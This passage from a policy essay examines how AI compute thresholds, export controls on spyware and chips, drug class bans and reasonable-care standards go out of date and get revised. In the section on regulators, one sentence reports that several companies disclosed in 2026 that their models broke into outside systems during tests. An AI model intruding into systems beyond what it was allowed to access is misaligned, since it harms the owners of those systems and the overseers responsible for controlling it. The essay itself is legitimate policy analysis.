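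Legislators removed that power in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among changes made to "address opposition concerns". The Department of Technology must instead advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

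The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027. The department collected suggestions through an online form and considered only those it received before June 1, 2026. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, listed a due date for every year until 2039 but no filed report.

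Even if the department gives its advice promptly, the advice would take a year to take effect. California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so if the department recommends a new threshold this winter and legislators adopt it in 2027, it will apply from January 2028. An urgent bill can take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The law's criteria also favour keeping compute as the proxy. Under section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A compute threshold is simple to apply and gives developers good advance notice, which a capability trigger does not. Only the verification criterion counts somewhat against compute,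 since regulators mostly rely on developers' own figures.

The department's task is to make the definitions fit models "at the frontier" and developers with large resources. That gives it a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, but little reason to recommend covering a model like R1, which was cheap to train and still very capable. The law also requires the department to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the department's advice would probably follow the federal threshold, which federal officials could only raise.

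Yearly advice still has some value because it obliges an agency to look at the evidence and publish a view, which gives legislators who want to change the law a text to start from. But the original bill would have let the Attorney General begin to close a dangerous gap without waiting for the next legislative session. The Attorney General might still have left that power unused, as the Commission has so far, or used it mainly to exempt companies.

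### A spyware control that caught researchers

The export control on intrusion software needed a different kind of revision because it was too broad from the start. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that had agreed on the 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption, added the tools behind spyware to its control list. The threat model was a company selling spyware to a repressive government. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had linked products from two European companies, Gamma and Hacking Team, to attacks on activists and journalists in countries including Bahrain and Morocco.

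The drafters used a technical description as their proxy, defining intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then either to take or change data or to make a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, operate and deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

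Defenders need much of the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the program to the manufacturer with an explanation of how it works. If the manufacturer is abroad, the explanation is an export. A company under attack may also need to send samples and analysis to specialists in several countries within hours, while a licence can take weeks. The drafters had described what spyware makers do with software but left out what made it dangerous, which was its sale to an abusive customer.

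The EU began to apply the control at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau received close to 300 comments within two months, many from security companies and researchers. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, or even tens of thousands, to do its ordinary security work. That autumn HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest for researchers in Japan because the Wassenaar rules there were difficult to comply with.

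The bureau shelved its proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members. Wassenaar decisions need everyone's agreement, and at the end of 2016 the 41 member states failed to agree on most of what the United States wanted. They reached agreement a year later, by which time the American delegation included security researchers such as Katie Moussouris, who could explain how people in the field share information.

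The December 2017 text excludes technical knowledge that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. These exclusions depend on why someone shares the knowledge, which was not a factor in the original description. The text also narrows the control on software to products designed for functions such as the "command and control" of intrusion software. That wording fits a spyware operator's console better than a researcher's test program.

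The United States took nearly four more years to adopt the control. The bureau published its rule in October 2021, with an exception that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. Companies still need a licence for many government customers, and for most private customers in countries such as China and Russia. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, more than six and a half years after the comment period on the first proposal closed.

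Public consultation worked well for finding the problem. American officials learned within two months that the Wassenaar text would hurt defenders, before it bound anyone in the United States. The Wassenaar negotiators had not held a comparable public consultation before they adopted it. Revision was slow because 41 governments had to agree and each then had to change its own rules. The EU took about a year to adopt the 2017 wording, and the broader text stayed in force there until then.

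The new text suited researchers better but did less to curb the spyware trade. Italy had licensed Hacking Team to export its products worldwide, and restricted the company only after a leak in 2015 exposed its customers. By 2021 the best-known spyware company was NSO Group in Israel. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, although it bases its control list on Wassenaar's. Two weeks after publishing its intrusion-software rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Listing NSO took one agency decision and required no definition of spyware, but it did nothing about companies that officials hadn't yet identified.

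### Reviews on a schedule

Requiring a review every few years seldom speeds up revision as intended. McCray, Oye and Petersen surveyed American environmental, health and safety programmes for *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010) and found only five that tried to update existing rules routinely as knowledge improved.

Under planned adaptation, officials revise a rule when relevant knowledge appears, and they also take steps to produce that knowledge. Examples include programmes for air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. In aircraft safety, one agency investigates accidents and recommends changes, while another writes the rules and has to answer the recommendations. The investigators don't write the rules, so they have no reason to defend one that failed.

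Even a well-known review programme can fall far behind schedule. American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years since 1980. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut it tenfold. It did so after an environmental group sued over the overdue review and a court set a deadline.

AI rules usually have only part of this arrangement. The Commission can change its threshold but has no fixed date for reviewing it, and Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. California has a review date but can't act on the resulting advice without a new statute. BIS can change its chip limits whenever it likes and has done so several times, usually in response to a product or a policy change rather than a planned study.

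The select-agent programme has a review schedule and the power to change its list, but its last review took more than four years. The schedule limits only the time between reviews, not how long each one takes. A deadline for starting a review is therefore much weaker than a deadline for finishing one. Requiring officials to publish a decision with reasons would be stronger still, because they would have to explain even a decision to change nothing.

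Someone also has to be able to enforce the duty. An EU government that wanted a new compute threshold could in principle sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to show that a change was "necessary", which the Act leaves largely to the Commission's judgement. The American environmental group had a much easier case, since anyone can check whether five years have passed.

The more promising parts of current AI law are those that gather information. The European Commission has a scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models, and both the EU and California now receive some incident reports. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it reviews. Training compute is harder to study because companies have become more secretive about it. Officials could count how many models exceed a compute threshold, but they would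 learn little about the models below it unless they tested some of those too.

### Does a regulator do better than a statute?

The usual argument for letting a regulator change a rule's trigger is that legislatures are slow, and some of the record supports it. The CDC added hybrids of SARS and the covid virus to the select-agent list in a day, and BIS took about a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used with its A800 chip. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved in the summer of 2026 had reached the U.S. House floor by mid-September.

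The table gives weaker support. Agencies or presidents made seven of the nine revisions, with a median lag of about four years. The European Parliament and the Council made the other two, which took 11 months and 2 years 8 months. The comparison favors the EU, because both times its lawmakers already had a suitable bill pending when the problem became urgent. Still, the table does show that agencies and presidents often don't use their power to act quickly.

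Officials have reasons not to use it. People who lose out from a change to a threshold may sue or complain to ministers, while nobody can easily blame an agency for a disaster that a different number might have prevented. Officials may also disagree about the purpose of the rule. The Commission describes its threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. But in the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, which made it an awkward time to exempt models from safety duties. The Commission has not explained the delay, so this explanation is a guess.

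Lobbying affects both regulators and legislatures. California's legislature weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents before any agency had a say. A regulator hears from fewer people, though, and the companies it regulates are often the ones with relevant data and enough time to attend every meeting. Lobbying by interested parties can improve a rule as well as distort it. The security researchers who criticized the intrusion-software rule had an interest in the outcome, and they were right about how it would affect their work. Because their comments were public, others could check the argument, which they could not have done with a private briefing.

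Companies also object that a movable threshold makes the law hard to predict. A large training run takes months, and the developer has to arrange staff, chips and contracts before it begins. Suppose the Commission lowered its threshold to 10²⁴ halfway through a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer would then need a risk assessment, better security and outside testing that it had not budgeted for. A notice period solves much of this problem. The EU gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025 two years to comply. But two years is a long time to wait if a model is dangerous, and the CDC's emergency listing would have been useless with that much notice.

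Companies seldom complain when a duty disappears without notice. If stricter rules need long notice and looser ones need none, even a regulator that treats everyone reasonably will find it easier to loosen rules than to tighten them. The EU's 2026 amendment shows how quickly even legislators can loosen rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This was about five weeks before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The amendment postponed those rules by 16 months, while the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, as National Law Review notes.

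Postponing a rule also does little to improve it. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that the EU had mainly gained time. Someone who wants stricter rules could make the same complaint, since the definitions companies will have to follow in December 2027 are largely unchanged.

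Over the longer record, officials have often loosened rules, but they have also tightened some. They raised the computer limits repeatedly and never lowered them, and nearly every change to encryption controls loosened them. BIS, however, tightened the chip limits in 2023 and extended them to data centres in 2026, and Congress extended the select-agent rules after the anthrax letters. Tightening usually followed something conspicuous, such as an attack, a scandal or a product openly designed to fit under a limit, while steady pressure from people who lost money under a rule was enough to loosen it.

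A regulator with discretion can respond to either kind of pressure, which is the best argument for letting it make changes in both directions. The FRONTIER Act would let officials make changes only upwards.

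## Rules designed to need less revision

Because officials often revise rules late, some drafters try to write rules that need fewer revisions. They can make a threshold move automatically, or attach duties to companies, which change more slowly than models. They can ban a whole class of things, including ones nobody has made yet. Or they can leave out the technical detail and require people to take reasonable care. All these designs still go out of date, though in different ways from a fixed number or list.

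### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Erben and colleagues describe a threshold set at one tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Suppose that run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The threshold would then be 5 × 10²⁵, five times the EU's present one. On Epoch's estimates, it would sort some well-known models like this:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the moving threshold? |
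|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes, barely |
| OpenAI o1 | At most about 4.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The design is meant to drop older models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it also drops o1, whose reasoning training made it much stronger than one would expect from its compute. A strong distilled model can also be far below the threshold. For example, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens written by the leading model takes about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

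If someone later trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 is no longer covered either, although its capabilities haven't changed. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations can't be sure whether the rule will apply, because that depends on the size of its rivals' training runs. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose. Basing the threshold on the trend across several large models would make it harder for one company to move, but wouldn't account for better training methods. The researchers lean towards having a permanent regulator assess the threshold continuously, which requires expert staff rather than a formula.

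The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tied its threshold to the models that anyone could download. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted a closed model if training it took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that an adversary would not bother to steal a model weaker than one it could download. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the threshold as one that could rise.

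To give exporters certainty, BIS wrote that the threshold "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods then cut this to 10²⁶. The exemption would still cover closed models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could use the better methods to train a closed model with nearly three times the compute needed to match the open one, and export its weights without a licence.

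BIS was stricter about distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A model distilled this way from a closed model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would therefore have a count of at least 5 × 10²⁶, however weak it was.

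*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic, because a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights. BIS addressed this kind of objection in the rule itself, saying that it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ operations and that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. "Symbolic" seems too harsh for early 2025, when the best closed models were still worth stealing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But if an open-weight model had become dangerous, the rule would have relaxed the controls on closed models that were no more capable.

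Nobody found out how the exemption would work in practice, because BIS started to withdraw the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, 2025).

The same rule also used a simpler kind of moving limit, a pre-published schedule capping the chips that certain approved data-centre companies could install in any one country. The cap rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 Nvidia H100s to about 320,000. BIS wanted to keep these companies about 12 months behind the computing clusters needed for the most advanced models. A schedule lets companies plan years ahead, but how well it works depends on the forecast behind it, and BIS set no figures beyond 2027.

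### Triggers based on the company

A rule can also apply to a developer because of its size, whatever models it makes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this for the most advanced AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced, general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this trigger to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

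They compare AI developers to banks. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Much of the danger from AI also depends on how a company operates. It might fail to protect a secret training method or to vet its staff, or it might combine dozens of small models into one powerful system. A rule that applies only to large models can miss all of these risks.

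A company-based rule also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could regularly report any major new abilities in the models they are training, storing or using. Such a duty could cover unreleased research models like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike a capability trigger, a spending test gives companies no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

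SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, but a company can spend heavily on AI before it earns anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A spending test might cover such a company years before a revenue test did. Companies could try to stay under either limit by splitting into smaller ones, which is why SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

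The bigger weakness of a $1 billion trigger is that dangerous models get cheaper to develop. If a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost about $37 million in three years. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. Even at that rate, and without cheaper chips, the cost would fall to about $210 million over the same period. The trigger would then miss many developers who could build the same thing. It might have missed DeepSeek already, since the company put the computing cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at less than $6 million, not counting earlier research.

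*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that a few companies were a convenient target for regulators because progress depended on scarce chips and energy, and regulators could see who was buying them. Open weights weaken this advantage further, because someone who downloads a finished model needs no research budget. Lawfare reports that after the attack on its systems, Hugging Face ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face used the model for defence, but an attacker can download it too.

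Developers of open-weight models often do little of the testing that might warn others. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four testing approaches the researchers proposed, and most met none. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, so the result doesn't prove that the other models are dangerous.

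Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based rule may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work unless countries cooperate. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure instead. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because those companies would encounter new dangers first.

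### Banning a class of drugs

American drug law traditionally named each banned substance, so a chemist who changed one part of a banned molecule could make a drug that wasn't on the list. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, has many such variants. The Drug Enforcement Administration banned acetylfentanyl in 2015 and furanylfentanyl in 2016, and sellers moved on to others. A 1986 law let prosecutors treat an unlisted variant as a banned drug, but they had to prove in each case that its structure and effects were similar enough.

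In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class. The class is defined by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings. Any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways, and isn't listed elsewhere, belongs to Schedule I, the most restrictive category, even if nobody has made it yet. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in July 2025.

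Defining the ban by class seems to have discouraged new variants. GAO reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances fell by about 90% between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. Other changes probably helped. China, where many of the variants came from, banned the class in May 2019, and traffickers were switching to ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell. But variants were no longer the main threat. Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022.

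Some sellers moved outside the class to nitazenes, which are opioids with a different chemical structure. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl. The DEA banned one of them, isotonitazene, in August 2020. It has since banned other nitazenes by name, including seven in a single order in April 2022. It used to ban fentanyl variants by name too.

The definition also covers thousands of possible molecules that nobody has tested. Some may be harmless or even useful, because molecules with similar structures can have opposite effects. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, closely resembles the opioid oxymorphone. Scientists need special permission to study Schedule I substances, although the 2025 law made this easier for some of them. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a faster way to remove variants that turned out to be harmless, but Congress left it out of the permanent ban.

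Banning a class of drugs instead of listing each one makes a new variant illegal until officials exempt it, rather than legal until they ban it. If officials are slow, the law then bans too much instead of too little. That may be a good tradeoff for street drugs, since few people have a legitimate need for an untested opioid. It would be a worse one for AI models, most of which are harmless and useful.

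AI also has no equivalent of the fentanyl molecule to base a definition on. Two models with the same design and size can have very different abilities if they were trained on different data. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers could find a better technical property than training compute, and think an unfamiliar one might be even harder to define. Defining a class by what its systems produce is more workable. The EU's ban on nudification tools takes this approach, but it works because people can easily recognise the harmful output. A list of harmful outputs would not cover a danger nobody has thought of.

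### Reasonable care

Lawmakers can avoid much of the technical detail by requiring people to act reasonably and leaving the courts to decide what that means. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's Attorney General could have sued those who failed.

In a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed when this approach costs less. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule usually costs more to write. A standard costs more to follow and enforce, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. How often the law applies therefore matters a great deal. A rule is cheaper when

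n × (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule) > extra cost of writing the rule

where n is the number of cases. Millions of people drive every day, so it is worth working out a speed limit once.

For a rule that goes out of date, n should count only the cases that arise before someone has to rewrite it. Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models costs $2 million more to write than a standard, and saves $50,000 in legal advice and enforcement on each release decision a developer makes. The rule pays for itself after 40 decisions, which takes a year if ten developers each make four a year. If new training methods make it obsolete after six months, the standard would have been cheaper. This invented example shows why a standard can suit an industry with few companies and fast-changing technology.

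Courts can also apply a standard to technology that was unknown when the standard first developed. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. No law required tugs to have radios for this purpose, and most tug companies did not supply them. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The ruling required no new legislation, but it came in 1932, four years after the barges sank.

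A delay like that is tolerable when the damage is some lost coal and the owner can pay for it. After a man-made epidemic, a ruling on what the developer should have done would come far too late, and no company could pay for the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit might still make developers more careful if they could roughly predict what a court would expect.

Prediction is difficult while safety practices are new, and the practices can also get worse. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues that all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. If so, a court that judged a company by what its competitors did would expect less of it. The tug decision allows a court to demand more than the industry's usual practice, but only if the judge is confident about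 what better practice would be.

ARI also points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act's government-licensed verifiers would partly fill this gap by judging the largest developers' safeguards without waiting for an accident. This would keep some of a standard's flexibility, though the verifiers would need to know which safeguards are adequate.

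Making a duty flexible also doesn't fix an outdated test for who must follow it. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care applied only to developers of models above a compute threshold, so it would not have covered developers of equally dangerous models trained with less compute.

### Combined triggers and sunset clauses

The final version of SB 1047 covered newly trained models only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that the cost test effectively raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and it buys twice as much if the price halves. The rising threshold spares small companies without any amendment, but it also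 exempts more of the efficient models that a compute threshold already misses.

Whether a law requires both tests or only one has a large effect on its errors. Suppose that 10 of 50 models are dangerous. A compute test catches 7 of the dangerous models and 10 of the harmless ones, a company test catches 6 and 12, and the two tests overlap on 5 and 4:

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
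|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 3 | 10 |
| Company test alone | 4 | 12 |
| Both tests required | 5 | 4 |
| Either test enough | 2 | 18 |

SB 53 requires both tests for its heavier duties, as the FRONTIER Act would for its upper tiers. That makes sense for expensive duties such as outside audits, but letting either test suffice makes more sense for cheap ones such as filing a short report. A trigger that requires both tests also misses every dangerous model that either one misses, so it becomes less reliable as soon as one test goes out of date. Neither combination catches a dangerous model that a small company trains cheaply. To cover such models, a law needs another mechanism, like the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

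A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which is supposed to force them to review it. But they can renew the law without changing much, as Congress repeatedly did with the temporary fentanyl ban, or they can fail to agree. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the American limits on computer exports, expired in August 1994. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in place. Congress revived the Act for about nine months in 2000 and 2001, but did not pass a lasting replacement until 2018.

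If a law actually lapses, it no longer covers anything, harmless or dangerous. A sunset clause therefore suits a law whose main risk is covering too much. Legislators who worry more about covering too little could put the expiry date on an exemption instead. For example, they might exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations for two years, after which the threshold would fall to 10²⁵ unless officials renewed the exemption and published their reasons. If officials did nothing, the law would become stricter, and their delay would burden smaller developers.
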